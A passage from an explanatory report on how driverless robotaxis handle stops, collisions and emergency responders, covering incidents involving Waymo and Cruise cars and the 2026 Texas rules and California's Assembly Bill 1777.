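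Passengers can also be in danger inside a stopped car. Barmann reports that vandals attacked a Waymo car and left its passenger helpless. A car that stops whenever people stand in front of it is easy to trap, but letting it push forward would endanger people standing there for innocent reasons. An agent who can see the scene and call the police is probably the best available solution, if one is free.

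The incidents support different defaults for different triggers. After a collision, a car should stay where it is until a person has checked the scene, even if it blocks a lane. A car that has not hit anything and can still perceive its surroundings, like those at the dark intersections, should clear the lane before it waits for an answer. On a highway, the collision rule would leave a car that had only scraped a barrier standing in fast traffic. The check there has to happen within seconds, or passengers and other drivers face a greater danger than the one the rule prevents.

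Neither default works if the software misclassifies the situation. The Cruise car detected that it had hit something, so a rule to stay stopped after any contact would have kept it still. A car that ran over a person without detecting an impact would drive on even under that rule.

### Rules on stopped vehicles and emergency responders

Texas began applying new state rules for automated vehicles in 2026. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), the rules followed cases in which robotaxis had blocked first responders, and they require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules alongside recent incidents with Waymo cars in the state. One car tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane in March,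 and another entered floodwater in April.

California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and its main duties took effect on July 1, 2026. Companies must keep a telephone line open for emergency officials and equip their driverless cars with a two-way voice link. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Because there is no driver to cite, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

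These duties address what went wrong around the stopped cars more than why they stopped. An order to avoid an area keeps more cars out of a jam like the one on July 4, three days after the law took effect, but a car boxed in by other vehicles cannot leave when ordered to. Orders also may not reach the car if a power failure has taken down the cellular network.

The telephone line is for officials, so other road users still have to go through them. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a video posted in May 2026 in which a woman sat behind two stationary Waymo cars for 50 minutes and ten green lights before she called 911. An emergency dispatcher can now pass such a call on to the company, but a displayed number that anyone could call would probably have freed the lane sooner.
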